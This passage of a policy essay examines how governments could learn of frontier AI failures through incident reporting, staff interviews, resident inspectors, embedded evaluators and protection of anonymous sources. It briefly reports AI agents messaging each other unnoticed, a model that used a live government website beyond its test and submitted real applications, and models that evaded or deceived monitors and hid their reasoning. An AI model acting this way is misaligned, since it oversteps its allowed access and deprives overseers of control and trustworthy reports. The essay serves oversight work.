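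Proposals for AI have concentrated on protecting companies. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests shielding developers from legal liability arising from their reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends trying similar "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reporting. Companies have reason to want this protection. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may set out what engineers knew and when the company discovered a failure, which could help someone sue or prosecute the company.

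Legal protection for a company that receives a safety report gives it less reason to silence its staff, but the company could accept that protection and still dismiss an engineer who reports an error. A legislature could prevent this by granting the protection only to companies that agree not to discipline staff for inadvertent errors they report promptly. Most AI companies have no union to negotiate or enforce such a promise, so the law would also need to let employees enforce it themselves.

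Mistakes by AI researchers may also be harder to detect than mistakes by pilots. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores pointed out that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft are doing without waiting for a report. Pilots who stray into restricted airspace know that radar has probably recorded it, so the waiver gives them a strong reason to report. An engineer may be the only person who has noticed her mistake, in which case it is safer for her to keep quiet. A legal duty to preserve detailed logs would make the mistake more likely to be discovered and so give her more reason to report it first.

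### Which AI events suit the model

The aviation model works best for unintended events that could happen again elsewhere and have not yet caused serious harm. Near misses are the clearest example. If the OpenAI team that saw agents exchanging messages in May 2026 had filed a short report, other developers could have checked whether their own agents were doing the same. The team did not realise that the messages mattered, but pilots often don't know whether an event matters either, and NASA advises them to file a report when in doubt.

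American agencies have defined a near miss for AI. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices, written with the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), for handling incidents during training and testing. The practices define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

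Errors in evaluations are also suitable for this kind of reporting. An engineer might discover that a faulty test made a model look less capable than it was, and other developers might be using the same test. But if managers knowingly left the false result in a report to a regulator, that might be wrongdoing, and the engineer would need a tip line instead.

Containment failures are harder to classify. Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. Other developers could easily make the same mistake of giving a test access to live websites, so a report with the names removed would help them.

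The attack on Hugging Face was closer to an aviation accident, because it harmed another company. The victim of such an attack needs to know quickly who was responsible, and investigators need to question the people involved. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people stop volunteering information if they expect it to lead to fines. They suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two purposes. A proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* follows this approach. It would require reports of deaths and other serious events but keep reports of near misses voluntary.

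Mandatory rules would have to cover serious cases. GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. If the law does not require companies to report even an event like that, a voluntary scheme could replace accountability.

### AI schemes and the role of NASA

Several schemes for sharing information about AI incidents exist or are in preparation, but none appears to offer an engineer at a frontier developer what ASRS offers a pilot. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. How they use the agreement is unclear, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI introduced its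 own system for disclosing incidents and published six it had not previously revealed, as Hospodářské noviny's *OpenAI se snaží mírnit obavy z umělé inteligence* reported, but the company still decides what to publish.

The most direct imitation of ASRS is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented as a draft in August. The alliance behind it has more than 120 members, including the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the draft, a participating organisation would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days of an incident, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its fixes within 90. It would also report certain near misses. But Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) notes that SAFE gives companies that report no formal legal protection. The reports would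 come mainly from organisations, so the scheme would do little to help an employee whose company decided not to report an incident.

Healthcare staff can report AI errors and near misses to ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that has collected confidential reports about medical technology since 1972 and expanded its network in August to cover AI. It investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. But its reports come from hospitals and clinicians, who see how a product fails in use, not what happened while its developer was training it.

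Accascina argues that SAFE lacks a public body like NASA, with no power to punish and no commercial interest. SAFE's draft would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". In the United States, NIST is the most obvious candidate for that role, since it has technical staff and does not regulate AI companies. The October practices already ask developers to share near misses with NIST voluntarily.

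The same practices call for developers to share this information with the NSA, an intelligence agency, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The White House's AI task force has also said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and has put a senior Department of War official in charge of designing the process. An engineer could reasonably doubt that a report to NIST would stay there. Congress could reassure her by requiring NIST to delete names and forbidding other agencies from using the reports against individuals.

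In the UK, the AI Security Institute has similar advantages, since it tests models but cannot punish developers. NASA has the most experience, and its railway scheme shows that the agency can work outside aviation, but it would have to hire AI specialists. Finding neutral ones could be difficult, because many former employees of AI developers still own shares in those companies. Any recipient would also find it harder to disguise who sent a report than NASA does now, because few companies train frontier models.

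A scheme could start with reports that employees already make inside their companies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a developer whose staff report worrying model behaviour on an internal chat platform, where colleagues decide how thoroughly to investigate. The FAA allows aviation organisations to send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems, and AI developers could send copies of theirs to an outside body. Engineers would then not have to take a personal risk with each report. They would still need a way to contact the outside body directly, in case their company held back the most embarrassing reports.

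## Private interviews and resident inspectors

A tip line only helps if an employee decides to use it. A government can avoid relying on that decision by questioning staff on a regular schedule or keeping an inspector at the company. If officials talk to twenty engineers every month, none of them has to explain to a manager why she contacted the government. Some of the most useful people to question may have no complaint, like the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May 2026.

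### Monthly interviews

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues proposed that a federal agency regularly interview researchers at the top three to five developers, for example once a month. They suggested either CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, or the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). The interviews could reveal a dangerous capability while the government still has time to act.

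The interviews would also fill a gap in formal reporting. A 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to share the results of their safety tests with the government. Wasil and colleagues pointed out that a company did not have to tell anyone if its staff noticed something alarming during training, outside a formal test.

Interviews can also reveal disagreements. In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, a company is about to publish a model's weights, which nobody can recall once they are public. The model has passed its safety tests, but some of the company's scientists doubt that the safeguards will withstand new methods of attack. The executives side with their less worried colleagues. A regulator who read only the test results would never learn of the dispute.

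Wasil and colleagues suggest four themes for the interviews. The table adds an example question for each theme and a record that could help officials check the answer.

| Theme | Example of a question | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| The most impressive capabilities | What has a model done in the past month that surprised your team? | The transcript of that session |
| How much AI speeds up research | Who checked the last code change that an agent wrote for you? | Code review records |
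| Capabilities that threaten national security | Has a model recently got past a control that was meant to stop it? | Security alerts |
| Safety plans and culture | When did someone last ask to delay a release over safety, and what happened? | Messages about the release date |

These questions are about particular events because engineers can describe events more accurately than their company's culture. A question like "does management take safety seriously?" tends to get a loyal answer that nobody can check.

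Wasil and four co-authors wrote a companion paper on the method, *Understanding Frontier AI Capabilities and Risks Through Semi-Structured Interviews* (2024). In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same core questions but can also pursue anything unexpected. Officials can therefore compare people and companies while still having a chance to discover things they would not have known to ask about.

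### Who else is in the room

American nuclear inspectors have a legal right to speak to workers alone. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They watch the control room, sit in on meetings and read the problems workers have logged. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The operator must also provide an office where nobody can see or overhear a conversation.

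A separate rule, 10 CFR 19.15, lets NRC inspectors consult workers privately about radiation protection and other matters covered by the regulations and the plant's licence. Inspectors decide how much consultation is necessary. Workers can also privately tell an inspector about a suspected violation. These conversations may lead to a formal allegation, but workers can answer an inspector's questions without filing anything.

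Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have a weaker right to interview staff. They may question any employee at a facility, but only in the presence of representatives of the inspected country, who can object that a question is irrelevant. If the inspectors insist, they submit the question in writing and the government replies instead of the employee. The inspectors can note a refusal in their report. This procedure protects state secrets and works well enough for questions about equipment, but few employees would accuse their superiors of wrongdoing in front of an official from their own government.

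In November 2002 the UN Security Council authorised weapons inspectors in Iraq to interview Iraqi scientists and officials without Iraqi observers. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that by 7 March 2003 they had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Others wanted a witness or a tape recorder, which would have proved that they had said nothing disloyal. American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so many of those who refused were probably afraid of their government rather than hiding weapons. An AI researcher who declines an interview, or insists on recording it, may also have innocent reasons.

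### How a round could work

Suppose a law let an agency invite staff at five frontier developers to monthly interviews and required the companies to cooperate. One round could go as follows.

1. Each developer gives the agency a list of its technical staff by team, including contractors and people who left in the past year. The agency chooses 20 names, so the company cannot send a spokesperson or someone who knows little.
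2. The agency contacts those people directly and at short notice, and meets them away from the office.
3. Two officials conduct each interview. One understands frontier models and the other has training in interviewing. The employee may bring her own lawyer, but no manager or company lawyer attends.
4. Before the first question, the officials explain what they can promise. She may decline any question. They will keep her name confidential unless there is an immediate danger, a crime or a court order. Her employer may not punish her for taking part or ask what she said.
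5. The officials ask the core questions and follow up on the answers. They take notes, which she can correct.
6. Analysts compare the answers, and the agency demands records where it needs to check them.
7. The agency reports to senior officials without naming anyone. It reports an urgent danger the same day.

The law has to bar employers from punishing employees over an interview or asking what they said in it, because an agency's promise cannot bind an employer. The law should also protect employees who reveal trade secrets in the interview, even if the danger they describe does not violate any rule.

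Officials also have to decide whether to record interviews. Researchers from the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND chose not to record their expert interviews for *AI Security Priorities* (2026). They spoke to each person by video for about an hour and took structured notes. Without a recording, nobody can leak or demand one, but an official who joins the case later cannot check the exact words. Letting the employee correct the notes would reduce that problem.

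Only 5 of the 30 invited experts took part. That was enough for the early planning stage of a research project, but a government that heard from one in six employees would not know whether the rest had the same concerns. The agency should therefore publish how many employees decline interviews at each company. An unusually high number at one developer would be worth investigating, though it would not prove wrongdoing.

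### Choosing the twenty

The agency can learn much more from the same number of interviews by choosing the right teams. Suppose a developer has 1,000 technical staff, and ten of them know about a breach that the company has not reported. All ten belong to a security team of 100. If officials choose five members of that team at random, the chance that at least one of them knows is:

1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96) ≈ 42%

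The table compares three ways to choose 20 people. The last column is based on an assumed 50% chance that each person who knows about the breach will mention it.

| Whom officials interview | Chance that at least one knows | Chance that someone mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people from the whole staff | 18% | 10% |
| 5 from the security team, 15 from other teams | 42% | 23% |
| 10 from the security team, 10 from other teams | 67% | 41% |

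Even the best of these samples would probably miss the breach in a single round if half of the people who know about it keep quiet. Officials also do not know in advance which team to concentrate on, so they would have to spread the interviews across several teams and repeat them.

In the Medicare case, people at OpenAI knew of the breach for at least 29 days before the company told Australia. A monthly round of interviews would almost certainly have fallen within that period, while a quarterly round would have had about a one in three chance of doing so.

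Twenty interviews a month at each of five developers would total 100 a month, which two pairs of officials could conduct if each pair held three a day. Scher estimates that frontier companies have thousands of technical staff, so 1,200 interviews a year could cover a substantial share of them.

### Comparing answers and reporting upward

Interviews are more reliable when officials can compare several accounts. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list interviews as one of six possible ways to check whether countries are complying with an agreement on AI. They expect interviews to reveal violations partly through inconsistencies, but warn that the method depends on how well people can lie.

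Employees can give inconsistent answers without anyone lying. If one engineer says that a person reads most code changes and two colleagues say that people rarely read them, the three may work on different parts of the system. The agency can then ask for the review records, which it might not otherwise have thought to request. It can also compare answers across companies. If staff at four developers describe models evading their monitors and nobody at a fifth does, the fifth developer's models may behave better, or its monitors may be worse at detecting evasion.

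Scher, who also writes about checking an international agreement, suggests using signed statements. A developer would periodically submit statements from several employees, for example five or more from different divisions, saying that it was doing no banned research. An employee who knew of banned research would have to lie or refuse to sign, whereas in an interview she might not mention it. But the employer would know who had signed, so such statements suit simple questions of fact better than criticism of management.

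Useful information can still get lost inside the government. Wasil and colleagues describe a junior official who hears something alarming but does not know whom to tell, and a senior one who does not understand why it matters. An official may not realize, for example, that a model that greatly speeds up AI research is a national security concern. The agency should decide beforehand who receives urgent findings, and send someone who can explain them.

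Reports should leave out quotations, since colleagues may recognise an employee's way of speaking. If the agency has to confront the company, it should rely on records it has demanded and not mention the interview.

### Interviews so far

Several projects, some of them government-funded, have interviewed AI researchers. Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs officials on AI, carried out the one closest to a government inquiry, for the US State Department. Over more than a year, it spoke to more than 200 people, including government employees, outside experts and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, reported that workers at some leading companies had significant concerns about the safety of their work. Many technical staff privately thought that their company's security could not withstand a sustained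 theft attempt by a sophisticated attacker.

Gladstone AI also asked some researchers to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. No such incident happened, but even an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen, so the outcome is little evidence of whether they were right. Gladstone acknowledged that the estimates were informal and probably biased. The security concerns were more useful to a government, since officials could have tested the companies' defences. But Gladstone did not draw a random sample, so it could not determine how common those concerns were.

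In 2024, the research institute Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers about when AI might automate their own work and how to measure its progress. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. The researchers generally expected AI to take over engineering tasks such as coding and debugging first, but disagreed widely about how fast. The Institute's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) also used expert interviews, about what might stop AI from automating most intellectual work. Both projects asked for expert opinions about the technology, not for confidential information about particular companies' activities.

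In August and September 2025, researchers interviewed 25 leading AI researchers from frontier companies and universities for a study published in 2026. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep the models most capable of such research for internal use. University researchers were more sceptical than company staff that progress would suddenly accelerate. This could be because company staff had seen stronger models, or because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join those companies. An interviewer with legal access to the companies' records could investigate which explanation was right.

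These projects show that researchers will talk to outsiders about risk, at least in general terms. None tested whether researchers would tell a government official about a specific failure at their own company.

### From resident inspectors to embedded evaluators

Wasil and colleagues also proposed that the government place auditors inside companies whose AI could threaten national security. The auditors would have privileged access to security information, attend staff meetings and interview employees regularly. An auditor who heard in a meeting that a team had skipped a test could ask the engineer about it the same afternoon, rather than waiting for the next round of interviews.

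A nuclear inspector can learn a lot by walking around a facility, but most of the relevant activity at an AI developer happens on computers. Access to logs, internal chats and records of training runs would therefore matter more to an inspector than having an office on site. Placing two inspectors at each of five developers would require only ten people, though they would need technical support to examine what thousands of AI agents were doing.

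No government appears to have a resident inspector at a frontier developer. Instead, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside the company with access to non-public information. OpenAI quickly matched the pledge. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and speak with staff. This wording is similar to the NRC's rule on inspectors' access to power plants, but unlike that rule, Anthropic's pledge is not legally binding.

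Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Anthropic announced the choice before settling what the evaluators could see or how they would report. It is paying for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

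The negotiations were partly about what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over this as of 5 October, although Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have changed in some of the talks. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports but did redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

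Both companies have since reached agreements with METR, whose earlier work at OpenAI shows how much such visitors can depend on the company. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face attack but needed six, spread over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. An inspector with her own access to the logs could have looked for the missing transcripts.

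### Whether staff can speak freely to evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow employees to talk to outside evaluators, but Anthropic limits what its staff may share with METR, and OpenAI limits what Apollo Research may publish from such conversations. One proposal for preventing leaks in the October negotiations was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which would make private conversations almost impossible. It is not clear whether any of the final agreements include this measure.

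Formal permission to speak may not be enough to make employees candid at OpenAI, where two of the researchers dismissed in October blame their dismissal on their contacts with outside evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to him and to third parties, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes his account and says that working closely with independent safety organisations remains central to its safety work. Whoever is right, an employee there could reasonably hesitate to tell an evaluator something the company would not welcome.

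American whistleblower laws give little protection to someone who talks to a nonprofit or a consulting firm. Someone who talks to a government interviewer could get more, provided the law named the agency as a permitted recipient of disclosures. Embedded evaluators also have no general duty to tell a government what they hear. Officials may learn of it only if the evaluators publish it or the company allows them to pass it on.

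### Silence and coaching

An employee may hold back even in a private room with strong legal protection. She may fear for her job, feel loyal to her colleagues, or worry that bad news will lower the value of her shares. Some employees may trust their employer more than they trust the government. Repeated rounds of interviews could help, especially if employees can see that earlier answers led to action and that nobody suffered for giving them.

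Survey researchers have a method called randomised response for questions that people are afraid to answer honestly. Suppose officials want to know how many employees have kept a safety concern from their managers. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she says yes whatever the truth is. If it lands tails, she answers honestly. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is true, but officials can estimate the total. If 60% of people say yes, the coin accounts for about 50 percentage points. The other 10 points come from the half who answered honestly, so the estimated share with a hidden concern is:

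(60% − 50%) ÷ 50% = 20%

The coin protects individuals but makes the estimate less precise. The standard error, or typical error from chance alone, is about 22 percentage points with 20 answers and about 7 with 200. An agency would therefore have to combine answers from several rounds or companies. Because it would learn only how many people had a concern, it would still need ordinary interviews to find out what worried them.

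Coaching is harder to prevent, because employees are entitled to legal advice and a company may legitimately tell them what is confidential. Short notice leaves less time for rehearsal. Interviewers can also ask what happened on a particular day, which is harder to prepare for than a question about policy. If several employees use the same unusual phrase, officials can ask where it came from.

When the NRC questions an employee under subpoena, it can exclude a lawyer who also represents the company if it has concrete evidence that the lawyer's presence would obstruct the investigation. The employee can still bring a different lawyer. An AI agency could go further and pay for independent lawyers, so that employees do not have to rely on the company's.

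Lie detectors are a poor solution. Scher suggests research into better ones, but notes that scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening people. Baker and colleagues warn that better detectors could be abused. The prospect of a test could also deter honest employees from talking.

### Trade secrets

To judge a risk, an official may need to know a developer's most valuable secrets. Reuters reports that this can lead to arguments and redactions. Anthropic's staff, for example, are not allowed to share model architectures with METR. If an employee there worried that a new design would leave less of a model's reasoning in writing, as Balesni did at OpenAI, this limit could keep her from fully explaining the problem.

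Interviewers can limit the danger of exposing technical secrets by asking about a model's behaviour before asking about the developer's methods. The answer to "Can you still read most of the model's reasoning?" reveals much less than the answer to "How does the new design work?", and may be all that officials need. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may similarly request only information necessary for the inspection. If a technical detail matters, a small group with security clearance could hear it in a separate meeting.

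According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks between competitors but make it harder to compare companies. Government interviewers have a legal duty to protect trade secrets, so they could visit all five developers. But foreign spies would have reason to steal their notes. The agency could store the notes on each developer separately and let analysts compare only short summaries of the answers.

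### Inspectors who grow close to their hosts

An inspector who spends years at one company may get used to its bad practices, as NRC staff did at Millstone. A resident inspector may also see a warning sign without understanding it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The Government Accountability Office later concluded that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed the information on.

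The NRC normally limits a resident inspector to seven years at one plant. That would be far too long at an AI developer, where the staff and technology can change almost completely in less time. But frequent rotation removes inspectors just as they learn whom to ask. Assigning two inspectors to two-year terms that start a year apart could help.

Rotating inspectors may not prevent them from growing too close to a company, since this can happen quickly. In 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised large banks. He found its staff too deferential, and one of them said the problem had become visible within three weeks on the job. Officials from headquarters should therefore conduct some interviews without the resident inspector. If employees describe a serious problem that the inspector has never reported, her managers can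 ask why.

The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (2024) discussed similar pressures on AI policy. Nine mentioned how companies manage information, and seven mentioned cultural capture through status, in which officials are influenced by people they look up to. The paper recommends more technical expertise in government and independent funding. Both would also help inspectors, because an inspector who cannot read a log has to accept the company's explanation of it.

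Embedded evaluators also face pressure because a developer can decline to invite them back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had left out nothing important to their conclusions at its request. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

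A government inspector with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about losing access to the company, but might hope for a job there. A two-year ban on working for an inspected developer after leaving the post would reduce this conflict of interest. It would also make recruitment harder, because experts would have to accept a government salary and then wait two years before joining the employers who pay best.

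## Anonymity and speed where only a few companies do the work

Employees of AI developers are harder to keep anonymous than pilots. More than 800,000 people hold American pilot certificates, so a great many pilots could have written a report about a misheard instruction. Only people who know about an unreleased AI model can report on it, and the developer usually has a list of them. AI also changes faster than older industries. A regulator can spend six months on a report about a nuclear reactor and the same reactor will still be running, but an AI developer may have replaced the model by then.

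### Who could have written a report

A report's anonymity set is everyone who could have written it, given the known facts. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) point out in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* that the set depends on the observer, because an observer who knows more can rule out more people. An employer, for example, knows much more than the public about who attended which meeting.

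Suppose an anonymous report says that a developer switched off the monitoring of its agents during a training run, and that the model being trained had deceived its monitor in an earlier test. At the company, 40 people know the first fact and 30 know the second, but only 5 know both. If the employer has no other clues, each of those 5 has a 20% chance of being the author.

One of the five had objected to the run in a meeting, and the employer thinks she is ten times as likely to be the author as each of the others. If she has a weight of 10 and the other four have a weight of 1 each, the employer's suspicion of her is:

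10 ÷ (10 + 4) = 10/14 ≈ 71%

Many company policies encourage employees to raise a concern internally first, and New York's law normally requires it. An employee who does so becomes the main suspect if anyone later reports the concern to a regulator.

The other 29% is the chance that she is innocent. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. It is not public whether they became suspects in its leak inquiry because they had objected to new model designs.

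A measure of a group's average anonymity can hide the danger to one person. Researchers often use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to score anonymity from 0, when the author is known for certain, to 1, when everyone in the set is equally likely. *Waterfilling* (2016), a paper on the Tor anonymity network, gives an example with 1,025 possible senders, in which one has a 50% chance of being the real sender and the other 1,024 share the remaining 50% equally. An observer who accused the main suspect would be right half the time, yet the score is 0.6, which suggests fairly good anonymity. The five employees above also score about 0.6. An authority that wants to protect its sources should therefore look at how exposed the most likely suspect is.

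### How logs shrink the set

Records of who opened or printed a document can narrow the possible sources to a handful of people within days. In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor at an American intelligence agency, printed a top secret report and mailed it to a news outlet. On 30 May the outlet contacted the agency about a planned story and gave it a copy of the report. According to Garrick (2017), in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. The agency found that six people had printed it, and that only Winner's desk computer contained emails with the outlet. She confessed to the FBI on 3 June.

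American whistleblower law does not protect someone who gives classified information to the press. But an employer could use the same steps that trace such a leak to find who made a protected disclosure, so an authority should never show a company the copy of a document that a source supplied.

A developer can automate much of the search. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a system at OpenAI that can read internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. When a news article reveals something about the company, the security team gives the article to the system, which looks for files and channels containing the same information and shows who had access to them. In the example above, such a system could find the five suspects by comparing two access lists. The account comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught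 anyone this way.

Better security can make sources easier to identify. If a developer lets fewer people see a model's design, spies will find it harder to steal, but a report about the design will also have fewer possible authors. Automation may have a similar effect. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but they warn that developers may need fewer people as AI takes over their work. If 4 people supervise agents that do the work of 40, a report about that work may have only 4 possible authors.

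### Ways to enlarge the set

Employees and authorities can make an author harder to identify, usually by giving up some detail or time. If there are *n* suspects and one is *k* times as likely as each of the others to be the author, the employer would assign that person a probability of *k* ÷ (*k* + *n* − 1). The table applies this formula to the engineer who had objected.

| What the employer sees | Suspicion of her | Cost |
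|---|---|---|
| Both facts, known to 5 people | 10/14 ≈ 71% | None |
| Only the first fact, known to 40 people | 10/49 ≈ 20% | The authority cannot ask the company about the failed test |
| Both facts, after 40 people have learned them | 10/49 ≈ 20% | The training run may be over |
| A statement that this happened at one of five developers | 71% ÷ 5 ≈ 14% | The authority cannot confront the company responsible |

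The last row assumes that each developer has a similar group of suspects and thinks the account is equally likely to come from any of the five developers. If only one had switched off its monitoring, it would recognise itself in the account at once.

Leaving out a detail does the least harm if the engineer tells the authority everything and the authority omits the detail when questioning the company. Her answers to later questions can still expose her. Pfitzmann and Hansen note that similar wording or repeated grammatical errors can link two messages. If the company sees one report with the first fact and another with the second, and concludes that the same person wrote both, it has again narrowed the suspects to five.

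Delay protects an employee only if her employer cannot tell when she made the report. Pfitzmann and Hansen explain that the set of people who could have sent a particular message cannot grow, because they assume the observer forgets nothing. If the regulator's letter arrives on 1 June, people who learned the facts on 2 June are not suspects.

Journalists also protect sources by pooling their accounts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources said that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations. A claim that general is hard to trace to one person, but an investigator can't tell from it which test or log to request. Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans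 deserved to hear directly from the employees. Employees could supply the missing details at a public hearing, but they would lose their anonymity.

Routine interviews help hide who has complained, provided all the visits look alike. Baker and colleagues propose that companies periodically send all relevant staff to a building the inspectors control, and that every visit last the same length of time, because someone with something to report might otherwise stand out by staying longer. These interviews take up staff time, and they do not protect a source if officials later repeat a fact that only five people knew.

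Even a 20% suspicion may be enough to harm the engineer, because each of the other 39 people has a probability of only about 2%. Her employer would have weak grounds for dismissal but could still quietly sideline her. *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* cites a stricter standard, under which a sender is "beyond suspicion" only if she looks no more likely than anyone else to have sent the message.

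Being identified also does more harm in a small field. An accountant who loses her job after reporting fraud can apply to thousands of other employers, but someone who specialises in training frontier models may have fewer than ten, and some of them may have heard why she left. Her family may face retaliation too. The Institute for Law & AI notes that spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI, and that SB 53 does not protect family members, although the EU's Whistleblower Directive does.

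### Legal deadlines and the pace of AI

According to estimates from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, the length of task that the best models can complete has doubled about every four months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need for the task. At that rate, with four months taken as 122 days, the growth over 180 days is:

2^(180 ÷ 122) ≈ 2.8

If a model can manage an eight-hour task at the start of the period, its successor at the end would be able to manage a task of about 22 hours. The table compares some of the deadlines and delays described earlier.

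| Deadline or delay | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Company's incident report under SB 53, if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 1.01 times |
| Company's report of other critical incidents under SB 53 | 15 days | 1.1 times |
| First review of a report by the American nuclear regulator | 30 days | 1.2 times |
| OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach, counted from the breach | 83 days | 1.6 times |
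| Possible deadline for a retaliation complaint under the pending federal bill | 90 days | 1.7 times |
| Feedback from the EU AI Office | 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases | 1.7 or 2.8 times |
| Labor Department's time to decide a complaint before the employee can go to court, under the same bill | 180 days | 2.8 times |

An engineer who complained on day 90 and then waited 180 days for the Labor Department would reach court after 270 days. By then, the task length would have grown about 4.6 times.

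These figures are rough. METR, which produced the underlying measurements, considers them unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, and an increase in task length does not directly correspond to an increase in danger. Even if the doubling time were seven months, though, task length would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in 180 days.

Companies also replace their models within these periods. Zvi reported in *AI #195* in November 2026 that OpenAI had just released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. The first Astra model was then less than three months old. An authority that took six months to assess a warning about one model might reach its conclusion after most users had moved to the next. A report about a habit, such as accepting code that nobody has read, would stay relevant longer.

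If a retaliation case takes two years, a court can still award an engineer her lost pay, but it cannot bring her knowledge of the company's models up to date. Meanwhile, her colleagues have to decide whether to speak without knowing whether the law will protect her.

### The night before Challenger

The American Space Shuttle programme was an even smaller field than frontier AI. NASA ran the shuttles, and Morton Thiokol alone made their solid rocket boosters. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers that the rubber seals in the boosters' joints could fail and kill a crew. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast at the launch site, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that the cold could stop the seals from working. They advised against launching the shuttle Challenger below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

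NASA's booster managers objected. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to confer privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so another manager signed it. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument. The launch went ahead about 12 hours later. A seal failed shortly afterward, and all seven people on board died.

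Anonymity would not have helped the engineers, because everyone on the call knew who had objected. They needed to reach someone outside that group who could delay the launch, and they had one night to do it.

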